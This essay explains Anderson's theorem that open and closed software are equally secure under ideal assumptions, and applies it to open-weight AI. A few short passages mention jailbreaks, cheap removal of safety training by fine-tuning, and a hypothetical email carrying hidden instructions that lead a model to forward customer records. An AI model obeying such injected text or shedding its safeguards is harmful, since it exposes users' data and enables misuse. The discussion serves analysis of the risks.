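# Whether open and closed systems are equally secure, and what this means for open-weight AI

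## What open and closed mean for software and for AI models

For well over a century, people who build secure systems have argued about whether a system is safer if its workings are public or secret. The argument began with military ciphers and spread to software. It now extends to artificial intelligence, because some developers publish their models for anyone to download while others let customers use theirs only over the internet. In May 2002 the security engineer Ross Anderson proved that, under idealised assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally, as he explains in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Whether anything similar holds for AI depends partly on what "open" and "closed" mean, which differs somewhat between programs and models.

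### Source code, flaws and patches

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into compiled code (also called object code), the machine instructions that a computer runs. Buyers of a closed program normally receive only the compiled code. They can run it, test it with unusual inputs and, with effort, work out some of its design, but they lack the names, comments and structure that make source code readable. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone change and share it.

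A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules, for instance by reading another user's files. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, often a short program. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, but the exploit still works on each machine until someone installs the patch there. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's provider does not yet know about and so has had zero days to patch.

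Publishing source code is only one way to open a system. Anderson defines open and closed systems more broadly, by how hard it is to find and fix a vulnerability. This definition covers hardware, which people can often take apart with surprisingly little effort. It also covers the law, since a ban on reporting defects can close a system about as well as a tamper-proof case. In February 2003, for example, Citibank obtained an injunction against any reporting of weaknesses in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. They had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.

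Under this definition, openness is a matter of degree. The definition also links finding a flaw to fixing it, which makes sense for software because someone who can read the code can often propose a repair.

### The case for openness

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers. Under the second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher must not need to be kept secret and must cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a short note on a Tel Aviv University site, gives the modern reading that security should depend only on the secrecy of the key (a small value that the sender and receiver share), not of the method. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

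Methods are hard to keep secret because armies capture equipment, spies bribe staff, and anyone can buy a commercial device and open it up. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounted hearing from a former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre that the centre routinely assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. Once a method leaks, its owner has to design a new one and get it to every user, whereas replacing a key is quick and cheap. So a designer should keep the secret small and easy to change.

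Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the design, but they do not have to publish it. A cipher that would be secure if published is no weaker for being kept secret. Governments often keep their ciphers for classified material secret. They may have built these ciphers to survive exposure, in which case secrecy is an extra layer of protection that the ciphers' security does not depend on.

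Eric Raymond, a programmer and well-known open-source advocate, tried to close that gap in 2004, after thieves stole and published the source code of IOS, the software inside Cisco's internet routers. *If only Cisco code had been open source* argued that customers had no way of knowing whether IOS would pass Kerckhoffs's test, and that they would have had firm grounds for believing it would if the code had been public from the start. Raymond concluded "never trust closed source". His argument is about evidence, since publishing code lets outsiders check it but does not make it sound. His conclusion goes further than his argument supports, because a lack of public evidence that code is strong is not evidence that it is weak, and a vendor can also show its code to auditors under contract.

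Raymond's older and better-known argument is about how quickly people find mistakes. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) studied how Linus Torvalds ran the development of Linux, an operating system that several thousand part-time programmers built over the internet, and then tried the same methods on a mail program of his own. He concluded that, given enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly characterise almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. He named this Linus's Law. The short version is "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and people usually call it the "many eyes" claim.

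Raymond gave several reasons why this should work. Each new user uses the program slightly differently and so exercises parts of it that earlier users missed. A tester who can read the source can point to a suspicious line, while a tester without it tends to report a symptom and leave out what the developer needs to reproduce it. The search is also easy to divide, because the helpers report to a small core team and hardly need to talk to one another. This matters most for subtle bugs, where several routes lead from the symptom back to the cause and nobody can tell in advance which is easy. Many people trying routes at once will probably find an easy one sooner than a single expert who tries them in turn. Torvalds corrected Raymond by saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

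This evidence comes from one very successful operating system and one mail program with a test list of just under 300 people, with no closed projects measured for comparison. It also concerns bugs in general, not vulnerabilities specifically. An ordinary user who hits a crash wants it fixed and has every reason to report it, but someone who finds a vulnerability may prefer to keep quiet and exploit it. Publishing code also doesn't ensure that people will review it. More than 2,000 sites used the security engineer Marcus Ranum's first public firewall toolkit, but only ten people sent him feedback or patches.

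### The case for secrecy

Opponents of publication argue, in the version Anderson quotes, that if the software is public, "potential hackers have also had the opportunity to study the software closely". An attacker who has only the compiled code must probe it from outside, which takes longer and reveals less. Techdirt's *How Good Is Cisco's Security Planning?* (2004), a news post written just after the Cisco theft, records a further claim from the vendors' side, that secrecy lets the owner patch flaws quickly. The reasoning is presumably that a company with the only copy of the source can fix a flaw before outsiders learn of it.

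According to the same post, the vendors' first claim is that secrecy makes vulnerabilities harder for "anyone" to find. That includes friendly experts, so secrecy helps on balance only if the vendor's own staff find enough vulnerabilities without them. This is possible, because a vendor with skilled, paid testers may well use the extra time better than a volunteer project with two thousand users and ten correspondents.

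Vendors also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which makes their security reasons harder to judge. Microsoft's antitrust settlement with the US Department of Justice required it to share a lot of technical information with competitors, but let it withhold anything that might harm security if disclosed. According to Anderson, Microsoft then said that many more parts of its systems were relevant to security than anyone had thought.

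Both camps think that publication makes flaws easier to find. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from that, which is the question Anderson's result addresses.

### Weights, services and safeguards

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A training program runs over an enormous collection of text, images or other data and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces the right outputs. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a first training stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

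Adapting a finished model costs far less than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional data, such as a collection of radiological images, to make it better at a particular job. This changes the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can do it on their own or rented computers, for any purpose.

A developer can also let people use a model without giving them the weights. The model then runs on computers the developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. Users usually interact with a system that includes more than the model itself. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

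The distinction matters for safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use, because developers build some into the model and put others around it. A developer can build in safeguards by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to decline harmful requests, or training it to resist known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safeguards). The provider can add safeguards around the model by filtering out harmful requests and answers, watching for patterns of misuse, and closing abusers' accounts.

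Someone who downloads the weights can run the model at home without the provider's filters and monitors. The download includes the safeguards trained into the model, but these are easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews a growing body of experiments and describes the safety behaviour that fine-tuning installs as shallow and cheap to reverse with further fine-tuning. Researchers have also removed a closed model's protections this way, since some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. With public weights, however, the removal is much cheaper and nobody can undo it. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering the training data seems to hold up better against this kind of tampering, though it may reduce useful abilities.

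### Between closed and open

Most downloadable AI models are only open-weight, though people often call any downloadable model "open source". The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but withholds the training data and training code. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running the model but not for training it, and with a restrictive licence. A fully open-source model comes with its weights, code, data and documentation, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. Experts still disagree about which components a developer must publish for a model to count as open source.

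Open weights give outsiders less than open source code does. An outsider who has a program's source code can read how it works and build it again. Weights alone let an outsider run, test and alter a model, but not see what went into it or repeat its training.

Bengio and colleagues lay out seven levels of access, with examples that were current when they wrote.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
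|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model to their needs without holding its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
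| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also download the data and the training code, within licence limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download all of it and use it for any purpose | |

The top four levels usually count as closed, even though a customer who can fine-tune a model has much more power over it than one who can only chat with it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects to the two-way split for similar reasons. It proposes tiers of release, with a risk assessment to decide how open each model should be. But companies and governments are still far from agreeing on where the strongest models belong.

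A developer can move a model down the table in stages, starting with a small group of testers, but can't move it back above the open-weight line once the weights are public. A developer that offers a model as a service can change it or switch it off at any time. After the weights are released, hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which will put off casual users, but anyone who has already saved the files can keep using them and pass them on.

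### The model as target and the model as tool

When people ask whether open-weight models are "secure", they may have either of two questions in mind.

One security question is whether someone can attack the model. Suppose a company uses a model to answer its email, and an outsider sends a message with hidden instructions that lead the model to forward customer records. The company is the victim and wants the flaw repaired. This is close to ordinary software security, and Bengio and colleagues similarly define the security of an AI system as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks.

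The other is whether someone can use the model to attack other people. If a criminal downloads a model and has it write malicious software, nobody has broken into anything yet, and the model is working as the criminal wants. A more reliable model would be worse for the eventual victims. Bengio and colleagues place this under safety, which they define as a system's being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction.

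People have long debated open and closed software by treating systems as targets of attack. They assume that whoever runs a system wants its flaws fixed, so finding and publishing a flaw helps that person. When an AI model is used as a tool for attack, the person running it may be the attacker. A patch that restores a safeguard then has no effect on that person's machine, because only they could install it and they wanted the safeguard removed.

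The two questions overlap. A person who jailbreaks a closed model to harm somebody else is both attacking the provider's defences and taking a step towards using the model as a weapon. Attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A thief who stole a closed model's weights would harm the developer and then hold a capable model that no provider monitors. As of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed theft of that kind, although Bengio and colleagues warn that the data centres where these models run may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

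## The argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally

Anderson reached his result by applying reliability growth theory to vulnerabilities. Engineers use this theory to predict how a program's failure rate falls as testers find flaws and programmers remove them. It explains the rule of thumb in safety-critical software that if a large program must run for an average of 100,000 hours between failures, testers must test it for at least 100,000 hours.

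Anderson points out that the theory works for any class of flaw, including vulnerabilities, as long as there are enough flaws for statistical analysis and everyone counts the same thing throughout. When the theory is applied to security, a test is an attempt to make the program break its security rules. The failure rate, $E$, is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, whether a tester or an attacker makes it.

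### How testing removes a single flaw

Suppose a random test has probability $E_i$ of triggering flaw $i$. The probability that none of $t$ tests triggers it is $(1-E_i)^t$, which is very close to $e^{-E_i t}$ when $E_i$ is small. A flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being triggered by each test has a 37% chance of remaining undetected after 1,000 tests, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance after 10,000.

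In the theory, programmers fix each flaw as soon as a test exposes it, so only surviving flaws can cause failures later. A flaw's expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore its own rate multiplied by its chance of having survived. Adding up all the flaws gives

$$E(t)=\sum_i E_i\,e^{-E_i t}$$

(Anderson's main text prints this sum without the first $E_i$. That version gives the expected number of flaws left, not the failure rate. His appendix includes the missing factor.)

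Testing lowers the failure rate of large programs slowly, because their flaws differ enormously in how often they show up. If every flaw were equally easy to find, the failure rate would fall exponentially, which is much faster.

### Why large programs improve slowly

A hypothetical program has one flaw that shows up every 10 hours of testing on average, another every 100 hours, another every 1,000 hours, and so on without end. After 1,000 hours of testing, the first two are almost certainly gone. The flaws rarer than one in 1,000 hours are mostly still there, but they rarely cause a failure. The program now fails about once every 2,100 hours on average, and nearly four-fifths of that failure rate comes from the 1,000-hour flaw, which may or may not have survived.

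To make the system ten times more reliable, the testers have to remove the 1,000-hour flaw and have a decent chance of catching the 10,000-hour one, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. Each further tenfold improvement takes ten times as much testing as the last.

A real program has more flaws, at less tidy intervals. Anderson's appendix replaces the list with a density, $\rho(\varepsilon)$, which gives the number of flaws per unit of failure rate around the rate $\varepsilon$. The important case is $\rho(\varepsilon)\approx K/\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the initial defect constant, a number set by the quality of the original code. This density puts the same number of flaws, about $2.3K$, into every tenfold range of rates, just as the toy program has one flaw in each. The sum then becomes an integral:

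$$E(t)=\int \varepsilon\,\rho(\varepsilon)\,e^{-\varepsilon t}\,d\varepsilon\;\approx\;\int K e^{-\varepsilon t}\,d\varepsilon\;=\;\frac{K}{t}$$

Common flaws do more damage, which gives the $\varepsilon$ in front, but they are also scarcer, which gives the $1/\varepsilon$ in the density, and the two factors cancel. The average time between failures is then $t/K$, which is proportional to the testing effort. Setting $K=1$ gives the engineers' rule of thumb, and with a larger $K$ the program needs even more testing to reach the same average.

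### How much of this is proved

Two groups derived results of this kind in the mid-1990s. In 1996, with funding from the British nuclear industry, Bishop and Bloomfield worked out the worst case in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. After $t$ hours of testing, a flaw that shows up very often has probably been removed, and one that shows up very rarely adds little to the failure rate. The worst flaw is one that shows up once every $t$ hours on average, and it contributes $1/(et)$ to the failure rate, where $e$ is about 2.718. A program that started with $N$ flaws therefore has an expected failure rate of at most $N/(et)$, however often each flaw shows up. For example, a program that started with 100 flaws should run for at least 272 hours between failures, on average, after 10,000 hours of testing.

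Bishop and Bloomfield compared this bound with records from experimental programs, industrial software and telephone exchanges. Most measurements fell within the bound, with some exceptions when people began using the software in new ways. One type of exchange sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the bound's minimum. A gap like this is expected because the bound is a worst case, and real flaws don't all have the most harmful failure rate at the same moment.

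Brady, Anderson and Ball reached a similar bound through an analogy with thermodynamics in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999). They did the work in 1995–96, but a conference referee told them about Bishop and Bloomfield's paper, and they eventually issued their own as a technical report.

Their bound also follows from counting. At time $t$, testers are removing flaws at the rate $E$. This rate only falls as testing goes on, so they have already removed at least $E \times t$ flaws. They cannot have removed more flaws than the program initially contained, so $E \times t$ cannot exceed that number.

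This shows that the failure rate falls at least as fast as some constant divided by $t$, but not whether it falls much faster. Brady and colleagues argue that in large systems it doesn't, and that $E \times t$ stays close to a constant over a wide range, once the tests far outnumber the original flaws but cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

The second step is less well supported than the first. If all the flaws had the same rate, $E \times t$ would rise, peak and then drop towards zero. $K/t$ lasts only if the flaws' rates are widely spread. That is an empirical claim about real software, which Brady and colleagues infer partly from how hard engineers find it to debug large systems.

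### Adams's records of IBM software

The classic evidence comes from Edward Adams of IBM, who published an analysis of its customers' problems in 1984. As Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, describes them, the data covered design errors that customers reported from 1975 through 1980. Adams estimated how often each flaw would cause a failure on its own. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, reprinted his figures for nine major products, and the averages look like this:

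| Average time for the flaw to cause one failure (years of use) | Share of flaws | Share of failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the flaws were so rare that a single user would take 5,000 years to encounter any particular one. IBM could learn of these flaws only because so many customers ran the same software. The 1.4% of flaws that users encountered most often caused more than half of the failures. The pattern was similar across products, with the rarest class making up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the flaws in each.

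The data clearly show the wide spread of rates that the theory requires, but they fit the exact density $K/\varepsilon$ less well. The rows are evenly spaced, each about 3.2 times rarer than the next, so under $K/\varepsilon$ every row should hold the same share of flaws. The two rarest rows hold nearly equal shares, but further down the share roughly halves from row to row. Brady and colleagues describe the data as following $1/\varepsilon$ among rare flaws and a steeper curve, about $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$, among common ones.

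If the steeper density governs the flaws that matter, the failure rate falls only with the square root of the testing effort. That looks about right for at least one program, a command-and-control system whose test data Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The product $E \times t$, which should have stayed constant at $K$, rose from 22 to 70.

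Littlewood and Strigini caution that this evidence comes from one program analysed with one model, though they report consistently seeing the same diminishing returns in their own work. Later research suggested another spread of rates, the log-normal, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Bishop and Bloomfield used it in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* to derive a less pessimistic bound than their first. A wide bell curve is nearly flat at the top, so $K/t$ can still hold approximately for a while. On this evidence, $K/t$ is a reasonable first approximation for large programs, but it does not hold for every one of them.

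### Why the difficulty factor cancels

Anderson's own contribution was to ask what happens when flaws become harder to find. Suppose people who have only the compiled code need, on average, $\lambda$ times as many tests to find a given flaw as people who have the source code. Anderson cites an estimate by Fenton and Neil that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

In a system that is closed to everyone, $\lambda$ matters in two places. Testers remove flaws more slowly, so each flaw survives with probability $e^{-E_i t/\lambda}$ instead of $e^{-E_i t}$. Attackers also have a harder time with whatever is left, because an attempt sets off a surviving flaw with probability $E_i/\lambda$ instead of $E_i$. Putting both into the sum gives

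$$E_{\text{closed}}(t)=\sum_i \frac{E_i}{\lambda}\,e^{-E_i t/\lambda}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda}\;=\;\frac{K}{t}$$

Testing for $t$ hours without the source code is only as effective as testing for $t/\lambda$ hours with it. If attackers had the source, the resulting program would fail $\lambda$ times as often as one tested for $t$ hours with the source. Without the source, attackers succeed only $1/\lambda$ as often, so the two effects cancel.

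Anderson also makes the argument without algebra. Suppose a tester with source code takes 10 minutes to find the easiest flaw and 42 minutes to find another. If $\lambda$ is 5, a tester without it takes 50 minutes to find the first and three and a half hours to find the second. After the same number of hours, the closed system's testers have removed fewer flaws, but the next flaw takes just as long to find as it would in the open system.

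The open system's testers remove about $K\ln\lambda$ more flaws than the closed system's testers do, which is roughly eight if $K$ and $\lambda$ are both 5. Those eight or so flaws are still present in the closed system. Testers and attackers alike would probably have found them by now with source code, and probably wouldn't have without it.

Brady and colleagues had already found the same cancellation in a different setting. They noticed that code that runs only once in every $n$ tests adds as much to the failure rate as code that runs in every test. Rarely used code causes fewer failures per flaw, but it gets less testing, so more of its flaws remain. If we read $n$ as the difficulty of reaching a flaw, this is Anderson's result.

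The benefits of openness to attackers and defenders cancel exactly only if the failure rate falls as $1/t$. By the same algebra, the closed system is somewhat more secure if the rate falls more slowly, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example, and the open system is if it falls faster.

### Four combinations of testers and attackers

So far testers and attackers have worked under the same conditions. They need not. A company can let its own staff read code that it hides from everyone else, and a thief can get hold of code that outside testers never saw. The general formula is

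$$E\approx\frac{K}{t}\times\frac{\text{difficulty for testers}}{\text{difficulty for attackers}}$$

where the difficulty is 1 for people with the source code and $\lambda$ for people without it. For illustration, take $K=5$, a testing effort of 10,000 hours and $\lambda=5$.

| Testers | Attackers | Calculation | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the source | Have the source | 5/10,000 × 1/1 | 2,000 hours |
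| Lack the source | Lack the source | 5/10,000 × 5/5 | 2,000 hours |
| Have the source | Lack the source | 5/10,000 × 1/5 | 10,000 hours |
| Lack the source | Have the source | 5/10,000 × 5/1 | 400 hours |

The first two rows show the equivalence result. The other two rows differ by a factor of 25, so it matters a great deal who has access and when.

Software vendors would prefer the third row, where their engineers test with the source code and attackers don't have it. This makes the program five times more secure than a fully open one. It is the strongest argument for secrecy that the model allows, but Anderson replies that the advantage doesn't last.

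Before release, dozens of paid insiders might test a large commercial product for months. Then, in beta testing, tens of thousands of people outside the company may try an unfinished version. Beta testers have only the compiled code but are far cheaper. A sensible company will stop the inside testing once finding another flaw costs more than the damage it could do. From then on, most testing happens without the source code, which moves the product towards the second row.

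In the model, an hour of inside testing counts as much as $\lambda$ hours of outside testing. If $\lambda$ is 5 and a program gets 10,000 hours of testing inside and then a million outside, it is as secure as if outsiders had tested it for 1,050,000 hours. Attackers without the source would then cause a failure every 210,000 hours. A fully open program with the same total testing would fail every 202,000 hours, so the vendor's fivefold advantage shrinks to 4%.

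Anderson says that the outsiders would quickly swamp the insiders' contribution even if $\lambda$ were as large as 100. That seems a little optimistic. Suppose 50 insiders work 160 hours a month for six months, or 48,000 hours in total, and 20,000 beta testers follow them. With $\lambda=5$, the beta testers match the insiders' contribution after 12 hours each. With $\lambda=100$, they need 240 hours each, or six weeks of full-time use. Even then, the program is about twice as secure as a fully open one with the same testing.

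The answer also depends on whether the company has many outside testers and whether they report what they find. A specialised product with a few hundred users, whose maker keeps paying skilled people to read the code, could stay in the third row for years.

The fourth row describes a program whose testers never had the source and whose attackers now do. It fails five times as often as it would if it had always been open or always been closed. If the owner publishes the code, friendly testers can use it too, and another 8,000 hours of their testing brings the program back to one failure per 2,000 hours. If only thieves have the code and the outside testers carry on as before, the program will keep failing five times as often as a consistently open or closed one with the same amount of testing. The theft of Cisco's source code in 2004 carried this kind of risk, although Cisco's own engineers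 had presumably tested with the source, which would have reduced it.

### The comparison with auctions

Anderson expected readers to misunderstand the word "equivalent" and explained it with a theorem from economics about auctions. In a sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that amount. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. In an all-pay auction, the price also rises, but the losers have to pay too, much as both sides in a lawsuit pay their lawyers.

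According to the revenue equivalence theorem, these rules raise the same amount of money on average under ideal conditions, because bidders adjust to the rules. Suppose that two bidders each value a licence at a random amount between zero and 90 million pounds, with every amount equally likely, and that neither knows the other's value. In an English auction, the winner pays roughly what the licence is worth to the loser, which averages 30 million. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder's best strategy is to bid half of what the licence is worth to them. The higher of the two values averages 60 million, so the winning bid again averages 30 million.

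Auction rules matter a great deal in practice. When European governments sold radio spectrum to phone companies, small differences in the rules went along with huge differences in revenue. Britain and Denmark did extremely well, while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little by comparison.

The theorem helps to explain this by listing the conditions under which the auction rules don't matter. It assumes, for example, that bidders are indifferent between a certain profit of a billion dollars and an even chance of two billion. A phone company that fears it won't survive without a licence isn't indifferent, and may bid more in a sealed-bid auction to be safe. Bidders may also signal to one another during the auction, or scare off newcomers before it begins. An auction designer can use the theorem to identify such problems.

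Anderson wanted people to use his result the same way, by asking how a particular system departs from the ideal conditions and whether that helps attackers or defenders, rather than whether openness is good for security in general.

The comparison suits this purpose well, but the two results have different causes. Revenue equivalence depends on strategy, because bidders adjust their bids when the auction rules change, which leaves the seller's expected revenue the same. In Anderson's model, neither attackers nor defenders change their behavior. The same $\lambda$ slows both groups, who search in the same way, and the failure rate happens to fall as $1/t$. The auction theorem also follows mathematically from its assumptions, whereas the $1/t$ is partly an observation about old software.

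### What Anderson claimed

Anderson first presented the result at a conference on the economics of open-source software in Toulouse in June 2002. He had agreed to open the conference with a talk on an industry plan to build copyright controls into personal computers, and he added the new result at the start. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) used a $\lambda$ of 7 in its example and described the assumptions as "quite reasonable". It concluded that it "answers" the question of whether access to source code helps attackers or defenders more.

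Some people took this to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones in general. The Register, a technology news site, covered a talk that Anderson gave to a Linux user group in London under the headline *Open and closed security are roughly equivalent*. But the article itself quoted him as saying that a practical decision about secrecy would depend on how far a system "departs from standard assumptions about the statistics of bugs".

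Anderson published a fuller version as a book chapter in 2005, with "in an ideal world" in the title, and called the result a "partial answer". Most of the chapter describes how real systems break the symmetry. He also wrote, "I have not proved that open and closed systems are always equivalent."

He argued that an open and a closed system will become more secure at about the same rate, in the long run and other things being equal. His conditions were that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, and that the flaws are independent and follow the same statistical distribution. People also have to discover the flaws at random, and programmers have to fix them as soon as anyone finds them.

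Anderson's result holds "other things being equal", meaning that the two systems compared have the same $K$ and the same $t$. Raymond's "many eyes" argument is largely that publishing code attracts more testers, which would raise $t$, and many open-source programmers believe they write better code when strangers will read it, which would lower $K$. Both claims could be true without contradicting Anderson, who showed only that making flaws easier to find does not by itself give either side an advantage.

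He also did not say that attackers and defenders are evenly matched. If attackers were ahead to begin with, helping both sides equally can leave the attackers well ahead. The two systems in the first rows of the table each fail once every 2,000 hours, which may be far too often for a bank or a power station.

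## The assumptions behind the result and what happens when they fail

Anderson's stated conditions are that a program has many independent flaws, and that these are found at random and fixed immediately. The algebra also holds only if the difficulty factor $\lambda$ is the same for testers and attackers, and the program doesn't change apart from the fixes. Real systems break all of these conditions to some degree.

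Some departures from the assumptions make open and closed systems easier or harder to attack by the same amount, so the two remain equally secure. A departure gives a reason to prefer one kind of system only if it changes the failure rate by different amounts in the two. It can do that through the code's starting quality $K$, the testing effort $t$, or the ratio between the testers' difficulty and the attackers'.

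### Programs with few flaws

For any single flaw, openness can help or harm security, depending on how much testing has been done. Suppose a small program has one flaw left, which takes an average of 1,000 hours to find with the source code and 5,000 hours without it. Before any testing, the next attack is five times as likely to succeed on the open version as on the closed one. After about 2,000 hours of testing, the two versions have the same expected failure rate. After 5,000 hours, testers have almost certainly removed the flaw from the open version, but there is a 37% chance that it remains in the closed version, whose expected failure rate is now 11 times as high.

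A large program has flaws at every stage of this process. Openness makes the rarer flaws more dangerous, because testers have barely begun to find them, and the more common ones less dangerous, because testers with the source have already removed them. With the density $K/\varepsilon$, the two effects cancel. In a small program they don't, so secrecy helps while the program is new and openness helps once people have tested it thoroughly. Anderson thought the products in public vulnerability databases, with dozens to low hundreds of entries each, had enough flaws for the two effects to average out.

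### Delays in fixing and patching

Bishop and Bloomfield worked out that if each flaw causes $d$ failures on average before somebody corrects it, their worst-case bound rises from $N/(et)$ to $Nd/(et)$, as if the testers had worked for only $t/d$ hours. According to Anderson, Adams found that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. With $d=8$, a program that started with 100 flaws and has had 10,000 hours of testing might fail every 34 hours in the worst case, instead of every 272.

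Slow repair helps attackers against both open and closed systems. It may hurt open systems less, since testers who can read the source tend to send more useful reports, as Raymond argued, and programmers then need fewer reports to find the cause of a bug.

Patches also reach users late. Vendors hold them back because it costs money to test, bundle and ship them to millions of customers. Customers delay installing them because a patch can stop a critical system from working, and Anderson cites research suggesting that waiting is often rational. Until it is patched, a machine keeps the $t$ of its last update. It is also in more danger than before anyone found the flaw, because attackers can now look the flaw up instead of searching for it. Downloaded AI weights are an extreme case, because the developer cannot patch them.

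When Anderson wrote, most network attacks exploited vulnerabilities that already had patches. Attackers have since become much faster. Google's researchers put the average gap between a patch and the first attack at 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the gap at minus seven days, so the first attack comes, on average, a week before the patch. A few zero-days that attackers exploited long before a patch existed can pull this average down, so most attacks may still come after the patch.

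Defenders, meanwhile, have become slower. For its yearly study of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US government lists as already in use by attackers. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, as CyberScoop reported. In the same study, exploiting a vulnerability overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

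Delay matters for the choice between open and closed systems because $K/t$ describes only the long run. Anderson gives the example of a researcher who publishes a new type of attack. Anyone can read the Linux source code to see whether the attack applies, but trying it on Windows requires building test cases.

Suppose people with the source code need 10 days to find a flaw, people without it need 50, and a patch takes another 30 days to reach users. If the program is open, attackers can use the flaw from day 10 to day 40. If nobody has the source code, they can use it from day 50 to day 80, which is also 30 days. But if the vendor's engineers have the source code and the attackers don't, users have the patch on day 40, 10 days before the attackers would find the flaw.

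This is an advantage for closed systems, and it remains even though outside testers soon outnumber the vendor's own, as Anderson points out. His point concerns the average over many flaws, but here the two sides are racing to find a particular one.

Because of delays in patching, researchers also disagreed about whether to publish vulnerabilities at all. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recounts a 2004 workshop where Eric Rescorla argued that typical systems have so many flaws that fixing a few hardly improves them, while publication makes it easier to attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Rahul Telang replied that without publication vendors wouldn't write patches. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore describe data from Telang's side of the debate showing that publication made vendors fix flaws faster, and that attacks rose at first but the number of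 reported vulnerabilities later fell.

An open project has less choice about disclosing a flaw, since anyone can read the fix as soon as it appears in the public code. In the *Economics* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) cites a 2010 study by Sam Ransbotham which found that attackers turn flaws into working exploits faster when the software is open source. Slow patching therefore probably harms open systems more than closed ones.

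Opening a system also creates repair work. If a vendor gave its beta testers the source code, Anderson says, they would find flaws faster, but the vendor's staff would have to fix many more of them to reach the same reliability as before. The extra number, about $K\ln\lambda$, does not grow with further testing, but with $\lambda=5$ it exceeds 100 if $K$ is 70, the value that Littlewood and Strigini's command-and-control system reached. Some open projects already receive more reports than they can handle. *Security Stagflation*, an article from the Center for Internet Security, attributes the closure of some reporting programmes to such backlogs, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

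### New code

The formula $K/t$ describes a program that changes only when someone fixes it. Most programs also gain features, and new code starts out untested. Brady and colleagues showed that a program's failure rate is the sum of its parts' failure rates, so the newest code usually causes most of the failures. A program with $K=5$ and 100,000 hours of testing fails about once every 20,000 hours. If its developers add a module with $K=1$ and test it for 1,000 hours, the whole program fails about every 950 hours, and 95% of the failures come from the new module.

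Regular releases can cancel the gains from testing. Suppose each yearly version adds code with $K=1$ and gets 10,000 hours of testing. At the end of the first year, the program fails once every 10,000 hours. By the end of the tenth, the code from the first version has had 100,000 hours of testing, but the newest code has had only 10,000. Adding the failure rates for the code from all ten versions gives one failure every 3,400 hours. If the developers had stopped adding features after the first version, the program would fail once every 100,000 hours.

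Anderson expected this to count against commercial software, because vendors make their products as complex as they can get away with, while volunteers mostly write what they need themselves. In 2005 the free office suite OpenOffice was several years behind its commercial competitors in features. But the effect depends on how fast people add code, and an open project with ambitious contributors can grow quickly too.

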